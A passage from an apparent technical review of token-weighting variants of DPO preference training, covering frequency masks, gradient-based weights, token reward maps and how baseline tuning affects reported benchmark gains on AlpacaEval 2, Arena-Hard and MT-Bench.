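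Most of OTPO's advantage seems to come from giving the two responses the same total weight. On Llama-3 8B, weighting all tokens within a response equally while keeping the two totals equal raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.1 per cent for DPO to 52.6. Using the transport weights instead raised it only slightly further, to 53.4. When Li and colleagues kept the transport weights but set each response's total to its own length, the rate was 48.5.

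AAO (Ambiguity Awareness Optimization, 2025) gives a token a lower weight if the other response contains a close match. Dutulescu and colleagues criticise it for comparing input embeddings, which ignore context. A wrong "2" in the rejected response therefore counts as shared if the chosen response has a correct "2" anywhere.

### Frequency-hard DPO: removing common words

Frequency-hard DPO, a method from Saini and colleagues, masks common tokens instead of matching tokens between responses. It counts how often each token type (vocabulary entry) appears across the chosen and rejected responses of the first 4,000 training pairs. Types that make up more than 0.2 per cent of the tokens counted get a weight of 0, and all others get a weight of 1. The mask does not depend on which response was preferred, and the same mask applies to both responses throughout training.

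Saini and colleagues count shared tokens by taking the smaller of a token type's two counts in each pair of responses, so a word that occurs five times in one response and three times in the other counts as shared three times. On the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, 69 token types accounted for 55.1 per cent of all response tokens and 85.9 per cent of shared tokens.

Some of this concentration follows from frequency alone, since two texts on unrelated subjects would also share "the" and "of" more than any other words. The figures also depend on the dataset. In UltraFeedback responses, which resemble those Saini and colleagues used for their main training runs, the frequent types made up 36 to 41 per cent of the tokens and 47 to 52 per cent of the shared ones, depending on the tokenizer. About half of the overlap there therefore consists of less common words, which the mask keeps. In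 the sentiment experiment's ending, "sentiment based on my judgement", only "on" appears in the lists of masked types that Saini and colleagues print.

A better argument for the mask is that common words are weak evidence of which response people chose. Saini and colleagues used one set of pairs to estimate whether each token type was more common in chosen or rejected responses, then tested whether the association held in other pairs. With the Llama 3 tokenizer, the signal per token was about five times as strong for the retained types as for the masked ones. This supports masking frequent types rather than random ones, but the measure depends only on which words occur, so it cannot detect a common word that matters because of its position.

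Saini and colleagues also measured the cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients at several points during a DPO run. Leaving out the frequent tokens lowered the average cosine at every checkpoint. This is consistent with common words contributing to entanglement, though the researchers rightly don't claim that the mask removes it. Masking also shrinks the gradients, and whether both probabilities move correctly depends on the gradients' relative sizes as well as the angle between them. Some of the method's effect may instead come from masking the margin, which changes the gate.

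### Deleting words and comparing with human labels

Saini and colleagues edited held-out responses from the Helpful and Harmless dataset to test whether people's preferences depend on frequent words. They ranked the edited pairs with PairRM, an existing model that ranks two responses, and compared the rankings with the original human labels. Random guessing would match half of the labels.

| Text given to PairRM | Agreement with human labels | Average margin |
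|---|---|---|
| Full responses | 67.8% | 1.90 |
| Frequent tokens only | 51.7% | 0.09 |
| Frequent tokens removed | 61.4% | 0.97 |
| Same number of random tokens removed | 56.7% | 0.60 |

PairRM can barely rank responses from the frequent tokens alone, and removing those tokens harms its rankings less than removing the same number at random. These results mainly confirm that content words carry more of a text's meaning. A string of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks is unreadable, so PairRM's failure to rank such strings does not show that the words had no effect in their original sentences. Text is usually still understandable without its articles, whereas random deletion also removes nouns and verbs.

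Removing the frequent tokens also lowered agreement by 6.4 percentage points, more than a third of the margin by which the full text beat guessing. Some of that loss may come from deleting words that carried preference information, and some from broken sentences. Saini and colleagues acknowledge that editing changes the length, context and coherence of the responses, so the test cannot separate these two causes.

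The edited text also differs from the policy's input in training, where the masked words stay in the context and only their loss terms are removed. A closer test would leave the responses intact, sum a DPO-trained model's token rewards separately over the frequent tokens and the rest, and check how often each sum agrees with the labels on new pairs.

A mask based on frequency could remove words such as "not" and "no", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Neither word appears in the printed lists for UltraFeedback. Those lists include "can", but "cannot" stays in the loss. Saini and colleagues do not print the 69 masked types for the Helpful and Harmless data. "Not" is common enough in everyday English that it could pass the threshold of 0.2 per cent, especially in dialogues with many refusals.

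Numbers are a more definite problem because the full lists contain several digits and the equals sign. Under the Qwen2.5 tokenizer, which splits numbers into single digits, the mask includes every digit from 0 to 5. If the chosen response ends in "24" and the rejected one in "23", the mask removes all four digits, and the loss no longer compares the two answers directly. The lists also contain the marker that ends a response, so the policy receives no direct signal about when to stop. A short list of exceptions would be easy to add, but someone would have to know in advance which common tokens matter for the task.

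### GAW-PO: comparing gradients before training

GAW-PO, from Dutulescu and colleagues, estimates for each token in the rejected response whether learning the chosen response would also make that token more likely. If so, penalising the token would work against learning the chosen response, so GAW-PO weakens the penalty.

Computing a separate gradient for every token over all 7 billion parameters would be impractical, so Dutulescu and colleagues use a smaller probe. They split each weight matrix of the starting model into a frozen part and the product of two thin matrices, which capture the 64 directions in which the original matrix acts most strongly. This split leaves the model's output unchanged, and they need gradients only for the thin matrices, which contain about 160 million numbers. They don't train the probe, and the later preference training updates the whole model.

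Next, they add up the gradients of the chosen response's tokens to get a direction that represents the response. Before adding them, they divide each token's gradient by 2(1 − p), the size of the push on its logits, so that a few surprising tokens do not dominate the sum. They compute this direction for each pair, and also average it over the whole dataset. With g_t as the gradient of rejected token t, its score is

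    s_t = max( g_t · g_pair, g_t · g_average )

Each inner product is the rate at which the token's log-probability would rise if the parameters moved slightly in that direction. One pass through the network gives this rate for every token of a response, without storing each token's gradient. Taking the larger of the two values protects a token that is useful either for its own pair or for chosen responses in general. The larger value came from the pair's own direction for 79 per cent of the tokens. Scoring the whole dataset took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run.

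The last step turns the scores into weights:

    w_t = sigmoid( −s_t / largest |s| in the response )

Suppose a rejected response contains the correct token "24" with a score of 8, "so" with a score of 1, and the wrong answer "18" with a score of −4. Dividing the scores by 8 gives 1, 0.125 and −0.5, and the resulting weights are 0.27, 0.47 and 0.62. All tokens in the chosen response keep a weight of 1.

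These weights depend on context, unlike a frequency mask. Dutulescu and colleagues show a formatting mark that has a large weight in a response to a prompt that forbade it, and a small weight in another where no such rule applied. The score should also separate competing answers, since raising the probability of "19" lowers that of "18" when both follow similar text. It is less informative about tokens that the model predicts confidently. Their gradients tend to be small, so their scores stay near zero and their weights near 0.5, whether the tokens are right or wrong.

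*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea in reinforcement learning, giving more weight to tokens whose update aligns with the gradient of a reward model.

### A weaker penalty on every rejected token

Dutulescu and colleagues describe weights between 0 and 1, with conflicting tokens close to 1. But the scaled scores in their formula lie between −1 and 1, which limits the weights to between 0.27 and 0.73. Every rejected token therefore loses part of its penalty, and none can have more than 2.7 times the weight of another. In the rejected response "6 × 4 = 24, so 18", the wrong answer's share of the total push could rise from 32 to at most 56 per cent, and only if all seven correct tokens had the lowest possible weight.

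The average weight in their data was 0.489, so GAW-PO roughly halves the penalty on the rejected response. Even a constant weight of that size changes training in an important way, as splitting the update into two parts shows:

    G_c − 0.489 G_r = 0.489 × ( G_c − G_r ) + 0.511 × G_c

The first part is DPO at about half strength. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response, scaled by the gate. This second term raises the probability of a shared opening, which receives no net gradient under DPO. It also counteracts likelihood displacement, because the inner product can be about twice as large before the chosen response loses probability.

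The difference matters most when beta is small. Dutulescu and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B with DPO and GAW-PO at seven values of beta from 0.2 to 0.002, using the same learning rate, and averaged the scores on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. The methods performed similarly at high values. DPO performed best at about 0.02 but lost almost all of its performance by 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as beta fell and reached its highest average, 47.8, at 0.002. That was also higher than DPO's average at any of the seven values.

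At a beta of 0.002, a margin of 2 requires a difference of 1,000 nats between the two log-ratios. The gate therefore stays open for most of training. Because only the gate limits how much DPO lowers the probability of rejected tokens, DPO's collapse is unsurprising. Under GAW-PO, the open gate also keeps the fine-tuning term active, which raises the probability of good responses.

Dutulescu and colleagues separated this general effect from the choice of tokens by repeating the run at a beta of 0.002 with every rejected weight set to 0.489. The average score was 45.7, so most of the protection against collapse does not require any credit assignment. The gradient-based weights scored 2.1 points higher, which is evidence that they carry useful information. However, more than half of this lead comes from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where they scored 75.4 and the constant weight scored 62.4.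 On the other ten benchmarks, the average lead was 1.0 point. The HumanEval+ score also fell to 63.0 in a variant of GAW-PO that replaced the dataset average with two group averages, so it seems sensitive to small changes in the weights.

Random weights between 0 and 1 did worse than the constant, averaging 44.5, but they also varied more than GAW-PO's weights can, which may explain part of the gap. Shuffling GAW-PO's own weights within each response would be a fairer comparison. The baselines also don't include standard DPO with an added likelihood term on the chosen response, or any of the several earlier methods that use such a term. The constant-weight result suggests that this term could account for much of GAW-PO's stability.

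## What token reward maps show

Papers on token weighting often print a response with each token shaded by its implicit reward or its weight. Such a token reward map lets readers quickly see whether a method has picked out the right words. A map of implicit rewards shows exactly how far training has moved the policy on each token, but it is much less certain that it also shows why someone preferred the response.

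### Making a map

Mapping implicit rewards requires one pass through the policy and one through the reference model. Each pass gives the log-probability of every token in the response, because a language model can compute next-token probabilities at every position of a finished text at once. A token's implicit reward is beta × a_t, where a_t is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model.

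The rejected response in the earlier arithmetic example was "6 × 4 = 24, so 18". Its map would show −0.069 at the wrong answer "18", −0.022 at the opening "6", −0.011 at both the comma and "so", and almost nothing elsewhere. The mistake would have the deepest colour, but three harmless tokens would be coloured too.

Tokens are often pieces of words. In Rafailov and colleagues' coloured summaries in *From r to Q*, "Said" appears as "S" and "aid", and "250k" as "250" and "k". Summing the log-ratios of the pieces gives the reward of a word or phrase. If a map colours each piece separately, a word split into three pieces looks paler than a one-piece word with the same total reward.

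A token gets a positive reward if training has made it more likely, even if it is still unlikely. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer "19" a probability of 0.2 and the wrong answer "18" a probability of 0.6, and training changes these to 0.3 and 0.5. The log-ratios are 0.41 and −0.18, so the map shows a positive reward for "19" and a negative one for "18", but the policy still writes "18" more often.

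This happens with whole responses too. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO at a beta of 0.1. On new pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4, the implicit reward was higher for the chosen response in 71.8 per cent of cases, but the trained model gave that response the higher probability in only 49.5 per cent, up from 43.5 per cent for the reference model.

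In a more extreme case, Razin, Lin and colleagues (*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, 2025) trained a small model on pairs of routes through a graph, where only the chosen route visited every point once and returned to the start. On new graphs, the model's implicit reward ranked 99.3 per cent of the pairs correctly, but the model never generated a correct route.

### Four quantities that look alike

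Similar shading can stand for at least four different quantities:

| Quantity | Formula | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | beta × a_t | The policy gives this token a higher probability than the reference model does |
| Masked reward | beta × w_t × a_t | The same, provided that the mask keeps the token |
| Token-level KL divergence | D_t, sometimes multiplied by a mask | The distribution at this position has changed, whichever token the response contains |
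| Token weight | w_t | The loss counts this token heavily, in either direction |

Two tokens can have the same implicit reward even when the KL divergence at their positions is very different. If training doubles a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the log-ratio is 0.69 and KL(π || π_ref) is 0.004. Doubling a probability from 0.4 to 0.8 gives the same log-ratio but a divergence of 0.33, about 85 times as large. The two tokens would have the same colour on a map of rewards, but the first would be almost blank on a map of divergences.

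A masked reward of zero can mean either that the policy has not changed its probability for the token or that the mask has hidden the change. Even the unmasked reward is only one of many ways to divide the same total among the tokens, as potential-based shaping shows.

### Errors inserted into summaries

The best-known map comes from *From r to Q*. Rafailov and colleagues used a Reddit post by someone who gave a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 in an interview and was offered $38,000. A correct summary mentions the offer of "38k" and a "great entry level position". They wrote a second version that changes the offer to "250k" and the job to a "management position", then computed the token rewards for both summaries with their DPO-trained Pythia 2.8B.

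They report that the model identifies both errors and leaves the values of the other tokens much the same. They find it promising that the model still identifies "management" even though the false salary comes before it. An appendix adds two more posts, where the inserted errors are a "busted knee" in a summary about running and an "iPhone" in one about cameras. In all three cases, the correct summary has the higher total reward.

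This design is better than colouring a single response, because the researchers know where the errors are. But part of the result is guaranteed. The two salary summaries are identical up to "was offered", so every token before that point has the same context and the same reward in both. Only the tokens after the false salary can show whether an error changes the rewards of other tokens.

The map may also show which tokens are improbable under the reference model. The figure "250k" appears nowhere in the post, so the reference model probably gives it a very low probability, and a policy can lower the probability of such tokens further without having learnt anything about accuracy. Suppose that after "was offered" the reference model gives "38" a probability of 0.9 and each of 100 other tokens, including "250", a probability of 0.001. Raising every probability to the power 1.25 and rescaling,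 which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.8, sharpens this distribution. The log-ratio of the sharpened model to the original is 0.09 for "38" and −1.6 for "250". A map of these log-ratios marks the error clearly, although no preference data went into it.

Two controls would help separate these explanations. The first draws the same map for a sharpened reference model. The second inserts surprising but correct wording, such as "38 grand" for "38k". If the DPO model marks "38 grand" as strongly as "250k", it is responding to unusual wording and not to the false salary.

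Rafailov and colleagues call the salary example representative, and they ask for a large-scale study. Three posts cannot show how often the method fails.

### Sentiment words and stray tokens

Christopoulou and colleagues open *SparsePO* with a map of token rewards in two film reviews, made with a GPT-2 Large model trained with DPO to write positive reviews. They point to high rewards on a few opinion words, such as "pretty" in "pretty good" and "weak" in "the movie's storyline is weak". They also find isolated high rewards on other tokens, and argue from this inconsistent pattern that DPO needs a more explicit signal.

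The high value on "weak" is odd, because the word occurs in the rejected response and training for positive reviews should have made it less likely. According to the caption, denser colour means that the policy gives a token a higher probability than the reference model does. Either the policy has moved in the wrong direction on this word, or the colours show the size of the change without its sign. The salary map is similarly unclear. According to its caption, darker means higher, so a recognised error should be paler than the text around it, but the paper describes the errors as highlighted. A scale with one colour for positive rewards, another for negative ones and white at zero would remove the ambiguity.

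A later figure in *SparsePO* compares token rewards for the chosen review under three trained models. TDPO2 gives some reward to every token. SparsePO with independent masks gives reward only to phrases that Christopoulou and colleagues regard as expressing an opinion, such as "watch it again". With a shared mask, the rewards cover more of the text and are noisier. In the matching maps of KL divergence, TDPO2 stays close to the reference model on most tokens, while both versions of SparsePO diverge more on particular tokens.

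The colours in this comparison show rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the rescaling can create part of the contrast. If four tokens have rewards of −0.7, −0.1, 0 and 0.2, the usual method subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, giving 0, 0.67, 0.78 and 1. The token with a reward of 0, which training did not change, now has a strong colour. If a mask keeps only the last token, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.2, which become 0, 0, 0 and 1. If Christopoulou and colleagues rescaled in this way, TDPO2 could appear to reward every token just because one token had a negative reward.

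Some of the remaining contrast comes from the mask, which multiplies the rewards before display. A map of the unmasked log-ratios from the SparsePO models would show whether the policies, which are all that remains after training, had changed at fewer tokens.

In this task, researchers can test which words caused the preference, because the labels come from a sentiment classifier rather than people. They could delete or replace "watch it again", run the classifier on the edited review and measure how far the score falls. Repeating this for every phrase would show how much each one affects the classifier's score, and researchers could then compare those results with the maps from DPO, TDPO2 and SparsePO.

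### The token that ends a response

Liu, Liu and Cohan averaged each vocabulary token's log-ratio over all its occurrences in the UltraFeedback validation set, rather than selecting examples. A log-ratio of −10 means that a token has become about 22,000 times less likely. Most tokens had become less likely, and a small share of the vocabulary had changed far more than the rest. At smaller values of beta, more tokens had large changes.

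The end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a response, had fallen the most in probability among tokens that occurred at least 100 times. It fell further at smaller values of beta, and the models generally wrote longer answers. At the best setting for the Mistral model, a beta of 0.01, the average answer was about 75 per cent longer than before DPO. Liu, Liu and Cohan conclude that the models had learnt to prefer length.

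The training data make this plausible. Huang and colleagues used the same dataset for one of their models and found that chosen responses averaged 269 tokens and rejected ones 235. But the low reward at the end marker could reflect a preference by GPT-4, which scored the responses, for length itself, for completeness or for something else that the response lacks. For example, if a response leaves out a necessary warning, the policy could still add it at any point before the response ends. In the advantage interpretation, much of the penalty for the omission may therefore fall on the end marker.

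The end marker also shows why a map of one response can mislead. Every complete response has an end marker, so only the difference between its rewards in the two responses affects the margin. If its log-ratio is −8 in the chosen response and −9 in the rejected one, it has the darkest colour in both maps but adds only 1 nat times beta to the margin. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that their DPO models distinguished between the end of a chosen response and the end of a rejected one. Models trained without a reference model distinguished less between the two, even though they gave the end marker more extreme probabilities. A display of only the visible words would omit this token.

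Averaging the reward for each vocabulary token covers the whole dataset, which selected examples don't, but loses the context. If DPO lowers the probability of "18" where it is a wrong answer and raises it where it is right, the average may be close to zero even though the model has learnt what it should. The method can find general habits, such as delaying the end of a response, but not errors that depend on the surrounding text.

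### Short answers at the top of the attention list

Huang and colleagues list the tokens that AttentionPO weights most heavily on average. For the less thoroughly trained of their two Llama-3 models, most express a verdict, such as "True", "False", "Neutral", "No" and "Yes". For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the list also contains parts of negations, including "doesn", "wouldn" and "don". In rejected responses, it includes an exclamation mark followed by two line breaks.

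The list's scoring favours tokens from short responses, although these words look like sensible things to notice when comparing two answers. Each token's score is its share of the attention within a response, averaged over all its occurrences. The shares in a response add up to 1, so the average token has a share of 0.125 in a response of eight tokens and 0.004 in one of 250. "True" heads the list for chosen responses with 0.124, about the share of an average token in an eight-token response. "True", "Neutral" and "Negative" are typical answers to classification questions, and such answers tend to be short.

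AttentionPO's correction adds to the problem by giving the first token exactly the average share. Many occurrences of "Yes" and "No" probably come first in a response, where their share depends only on the response's length. Responses of fewer than five tokens get no correction, which may explain why "Ye" appears in the list for rejected responses with an average share of 0.82.

Length explains the negations less well, since "doesn" and "wouldn" rarely begin an answer or make up a whole one. Multiplying each share by the length of its response before averaging would give the weights that training uses and make the list easier to interpret.

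Other methods weight tokens by position. According to Huang and colleagues, D2PO (Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses a decay function that favours earlier tokens regardless of their content. Maps could test the assumption that the preference signal comes early. Researchers would add up the rewards at each position over many new pairs, subtract the rejected responses' total from the chosen responses' total, and see where the margin builds up. A concentration near the start would still need careful interpretation, because the opening words of a refusal can receive the reward for everything that follows from them.

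### Change, sensitivity and cause

Readers can interpret a coloured token as a place where the policy changed, a place where the implicit reward is sensitive to the wording, or the reason someone preferred the response. The log-ratio directly measures only the policy change.

A token's sensitivity is how much the reward of the whole response would change if the token were different. The token's own reward does not measure this, because an edit also changes the context of every later token. In "6 × 4 = 24, so 18", the correct product "24" has a log-ratio of only −0.02, so it is barely visible on the map, but the reward of "18" depends heavily on it. If "24" were "23", "18" would be the correct result of the last step, and its log-ratio might rise from −0.69 to 0.10. Measuring sensitivity therefore requires editing the response, recomputing the rewards of all its tokens and comparing the totals.

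To find the cause of a preference, researchers have to question the judge rather than the model, either by changing the text and asking for a new judgement or by asking which words decided the preference. A policy can fit the labels by using features that merely occur alongside the cause. For example, if careful answers in a dataset often begin with "Certainly", training may raise the reward of "Certainly" even though no annotator cared about it. The map would correctly show this change in the policy, and editing the word might confirm that the implicit reward is sensitive to it, but both results would mislead a reader about why people preferred those answers.

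### The same meaning in different words

Razin and colleagues tested how much implicit rewards depend on surface wording. They compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute a single score from the hidden state at the end of the response. Both started from the same language models and used the same preference data and loss.

In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that expressed agreement and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement, so the reason for every label was known. They trained four small models on these responses and tested them on paraphrases. Both the explicit and implicit reward models ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right in only about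 2 per cent of cases.

Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the implicit models were systematically giving a higher reward to disagreement when tested on the paraphrases, the opposite of the preference in their training labels.

The softmax helps to explain this. Suppose a policy gives the one-word answers "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Nope" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and training uses "Yes" as the chosen answer and "No" as the rejected one. The pushes on the logits of "Sure" and "Nope" cancel, because the chosen response lowers each by as much as the rejected one raises it. The logit of "Yes" rises and that of "No" falls by the same amount. For a small step, the log-probabilities change in these proportions:

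| Answer | Role in training | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Chosen | +0.8 |
| No | Rejected | −1.2 |
| Sure | None | −0.2 |
| Nope | None | −0.2 |

"Sure" means the same as the chosen answer, but it gets exactly the same negative reward as "Nope". Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If every training response is a single token and the hidden states stay fixed, an implicit reward model never learns to rank answers absent from training, while an explicit one can if the hidden states reflect meaning.

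In longer responses, how training on one text affects another also depends on how similar their hidden states are at each pair of positions. Where the contexts are similar but the tokens differ, raising the probability of a chosen response can lower the reward of its paraphrase, and lowering the probability of a rejected response can raise the reward of its paraphrase. The rejected response's paraphrase can then end up with the higher reward, as it did in the experiment.

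Razin and colleagues also trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses or translated them into French and Spanish. The table gives the share of pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
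| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematics results strongly support the main claim. After training on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems with correct and incorrect solutions, the implicit models fell to chance on similar problems from another source. The UltraFeedback results are less clear. The implicit models were less accurate than the explicit ones on both the original and the rewritten responses, but rewriting lowered their accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 8.7 for the explicit models. Razin and colleagues argue that even ordinary test pairs differ from the training data mainly in wording, which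 would explain the gap on the originals. The implicit models also did better than the explicit ones on mathematics and code after training on general chat, so they had learnt more than the surface features of the text.

They ruled out two other explanations for the gap. It remained when they trained explicit reward models on the hidden states of all the tokens in a response, and when they left the reference model out of the implicit reward.

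These experiments score whole responses and include no maps. But a response's implicit reward is the sum of its token rewards, so a paraphrase can reverse a pair's ranking only by changing the token rewards enough to outweigh the original margin. In the agreement experiment, a map of the original responses would probably have shown high rewards on words of agreement and looked convincing. The same model's map of a paraphrase would have shown higher rewards for disagreement. A map is therefore more trustworthy if it stays similar when the response is paraphrased.

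### Checks with a known answer

Researchers could turn the salary example into a proper test by inserting errors into several hundred summaries and counting how often the lowest reward falls on an inserted token. Two of the roughly 35 tokens in the edited salary summary are wrong, so a random choice would succeed about 6 per cent of the time. A stronger baseline is to choose the token to which the reference model assigns the lowest probability. If DPO rewards do not locate errors more often than this baseline, preference training has not improved the map's ability to locate them.

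Swapping the preferred concept would test whether token rewards reflect more than surprise. Researchers could train one model on labels that favour agreement and another on the same responses with the labels reversed. Words expressing agreement and disagreement should exchange their rewards, while tokens that are merely surprising should keep theirs. Researchers should then test both models on paraphrases, because a policy that had only memorised the training words would pass on the original responses.

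For real preferences, people have to identify which words mattered. Among the weighting methods, the closest check compares TIS-DPO's weights with words marked by GPT-4, so it relies on a model's guess about what matters to people. In a better study, the annotators who chose between two responses would also mark the words that decided their choice, before seeing a map. Several people would have to mark each pair, because a map can't be expected to match annotators' marks more closely than those marks match one another.

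The annotators would also need a way to record reasons that can't be tied to a single word, such as length, tone or an omission. Otherwise the labels would be based on the assumption that every preference comes from particular words, which is what the study was meant to test.

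## Whether token weighting improves the trained model

A weighting method can assign plausible token weights and still produce a mediocre model, or the reverse, so the trained models have to be tested separately. Most papers on token weighting use three benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. AlpacaEval 2 uses general instructions and measures how often the judge prefers the trained model's answers over GPT-4 Turbo's. Its length-controlled version estimates what this win rate would be if both sets of answers were equally long. Arena-Hard makes the same kind of comparison against an early GPT-4, using harder user questions. MT-Bench has questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.

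Saini and colleagues judged AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench with GPT-4 Turbo, and Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1-mini. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for all three benchmarks.

### Seven methods in one setup

The best place to start is a comparison in which one group trains several methods on the same data. Saini and colleagues had each starting model write five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model called ArmoRM ranked them, and the best and worst became the preference pair. They then trained the model on these pairs for one epoch with each of seven methods. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates:

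| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 47.8% | 51.6% | 8.15 | 48.5% | 32.8% | 7.60 |
| DPO | 49.7% | 52.1% | 8.43 | 50.4% | 34.9% | 7.66 |
| TDPO | 49.9% | 53.0% | 8.48 | 50.0% | 35.0% | 7.85 |
| SePO | 50.6% | 52.3% | 8.40 | 50.7% | 35.1% | 7.72 |
| SparsePO | 51.1% | 52.6% | 8.46 | 51.4% | 35.4% | 7.80 |
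| TGDPO | 51.4% | 52.8% | 8.42 | 52.0% | 35.2% | 7.75 |
| Frequency-hard DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 8.53 | 53.1% | 36.5% | 7.89 |

The four methods that select or weight tokens (SePO, SparsePO, TGDPO and frequency-hard DPO) beat DPO by small margins, 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.2 to 1.6 points on Arena-Hard. The stated uncertainties are about half to three-quarters of a point, so only the larger leads exceed them. TDPO, which gives every log-ratio a weight of 1, has the second-best MT-Bench score for both models.

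The paper does not define its uncertainties, but an ablation on Llama-3-8B gives some indication of the noise. One variant masks 50 low-frequency token types instead of the 50 most frequent. Such types presumably make up a tiny share of the text, so this run nearly repeats standard DPO. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 49.6 per cent, compared with DPO's 50.4, so two nearly identical runs can differ by about a point. Frequency-hard DPO's lead of 2.6 points is larger, but not by much.

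The effect of the mask's size is harder to explain:

| Token types masked (approximate) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 50.4% |
| 25 | 48.2% |
| 50 | 53.1% |
| 100 | 42.7% |

Masking the 25 most frequent token types lowered the score by 2.3 points, and masking 100 lowered it by 7.7. If frequent tokens only added noise, masking 25 types should have produced part of the gain. Either the method needs a finely chosen cut-off, or results vary between training runs by much more than the stated uncertainties. The main results use the cut-off that did best on this benchmark. If Saini and colleagues chose it for that reason, the results overstate the method's benefit.

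### Larger gains, with losses beside them

*Se-DPO* reports much larger improvements. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ArmoRM labels, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.8 per cent with DPO to 50.6 with Se-DPO, and the Arena-Hard rate rose from 36.2 to 43.3. But the MT-Bench score fell from 8.2 to 6.9, below the 7.9 the model scored before any preference training. With PairRM labels, the two win rates also rose, by 5.5 and 12.2 points, and MT-Bench fell from 8.0 to 7.4.

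For AttentionPO, the gains in the paper's abstract and introduction are mostly gains over the starting model, which any working preference method would improve on. The comparison with DPO and SimPO is less flattering. Huang and colleagues evaluated each trained model three times, with these averages:

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
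| Llama-3-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | 21.9% | 38.3% | 6.58 |
| | SimPO | 29.8% | 46.0% | 6.10 |
| | AttentionPO | 21.7% | 50.8% | 6.54 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 49.0% | 55.3% | 6.72 |
| | SimPO | 57.0% | 55.9% | 6.52 |
| | AttentionPO | 60.2% | 52.3% | 7.14 |

On the first model, AttentionPO ties with DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and leads by 12.5 points on Arena-Hard. On the second, it leads by 11.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and trails by 3.0 on Arena-Hard. Both comparisons use the same judge and the same way of computing weights. Gains this large are unlikely to be noise, but they appear on a different benchmark for each model, so the method is hard to recommend on these scores alone. A single evaluation on a Mistral 7B model was also mixed, with gains over DPO of 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.4 on Arena-Hard, and a loss of half a point on MT-Bench.

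Dutulescu and colleagues evaluated models on 11 benchmarks with checkable answers instead of using a judge. At the usual beta of 0.1, GAW-PO raised the average score of OLMo 3 7B from 41.02 with DPO to 41.99. It scored highest of nine models on eight of the benchmarks. Most of the gain over DPO came from BBH, which tests reasoning (up 4.4 points), and LiveCodeBench, which tests programming (up 3.4). On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, GAW-PO scored 3.5 points below DPO and also below the starting model.

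SparsePO had mixed results in Christopoulou and colleagues' tests. On their average over reasoning benchmarks, every preference-trained model scored below the model with only supervised fine-tuning, so the methods differed only in how much they lowered the score. On code, DPO led on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. SparsePO led on MBPP, a similar set, when the score was pass@100, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 100 attempts. This measure rewards varied output, which SparsePO's weaker tie to the reference model may encourage. But the learned mask barely changed during the code experiment, so the result is little evidence that learning which tokens matter helps.

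### The same baseline in three papers

Preference training has several settings that matter as much as the loss, above all beta and the learning rate. If researchers tune their own method and take the baselines as they come, the new method wins for the wrong reason. One sign of how much this could matter is how widely the baselines differ between papers. All the figures below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for models trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers to UltraFeedback prompts:

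| Method | Saini and colleagues | *Se-DPO* | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.4% | 38.2% | 49.0% |
| SimPO | 48.5% | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| TGDPO | 52.0% | 40.1% | – |
| TDPO | 50.0% | – | 37.0% |
| The paper's own method | 53.1% | 47.4% | 60.2% |

The first two papers both sample five answers at the same temperature and rank them with ArmoRM, yet their DPO models score 12 points apart, a larger difference than the gain from any weighting method in the table. Se-DPO's 47.4 per cent is a large improvement in its own paper but would be the lowest score in Saini and colleagues' column. The order of the baselines also changes between papers. SimPO beats DPO by 8 points in one and loses to it by 2 in another, and TDPO either equals DPO or scores 12 points lower.

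The papers tuned their baselines to very different degrees. Saini and colleagues tried three values of beta for every method except SimPO, for which they tried larger values. Huang and colleagues chose AttentionPO's beta from four values and used validation to pick the best of several checkpoints. For most baselines they used existing models from the SimPO paper, which had already searched for good settings. They also retrained TDPO and TI-DPO with some tuning, but neither performed much better than the starting model. On the two smaller models, *Se-DPO* uses LoRA with a separate learning rate and beta for its own method, but keeps the TGDPO paper's settings for the baselines.

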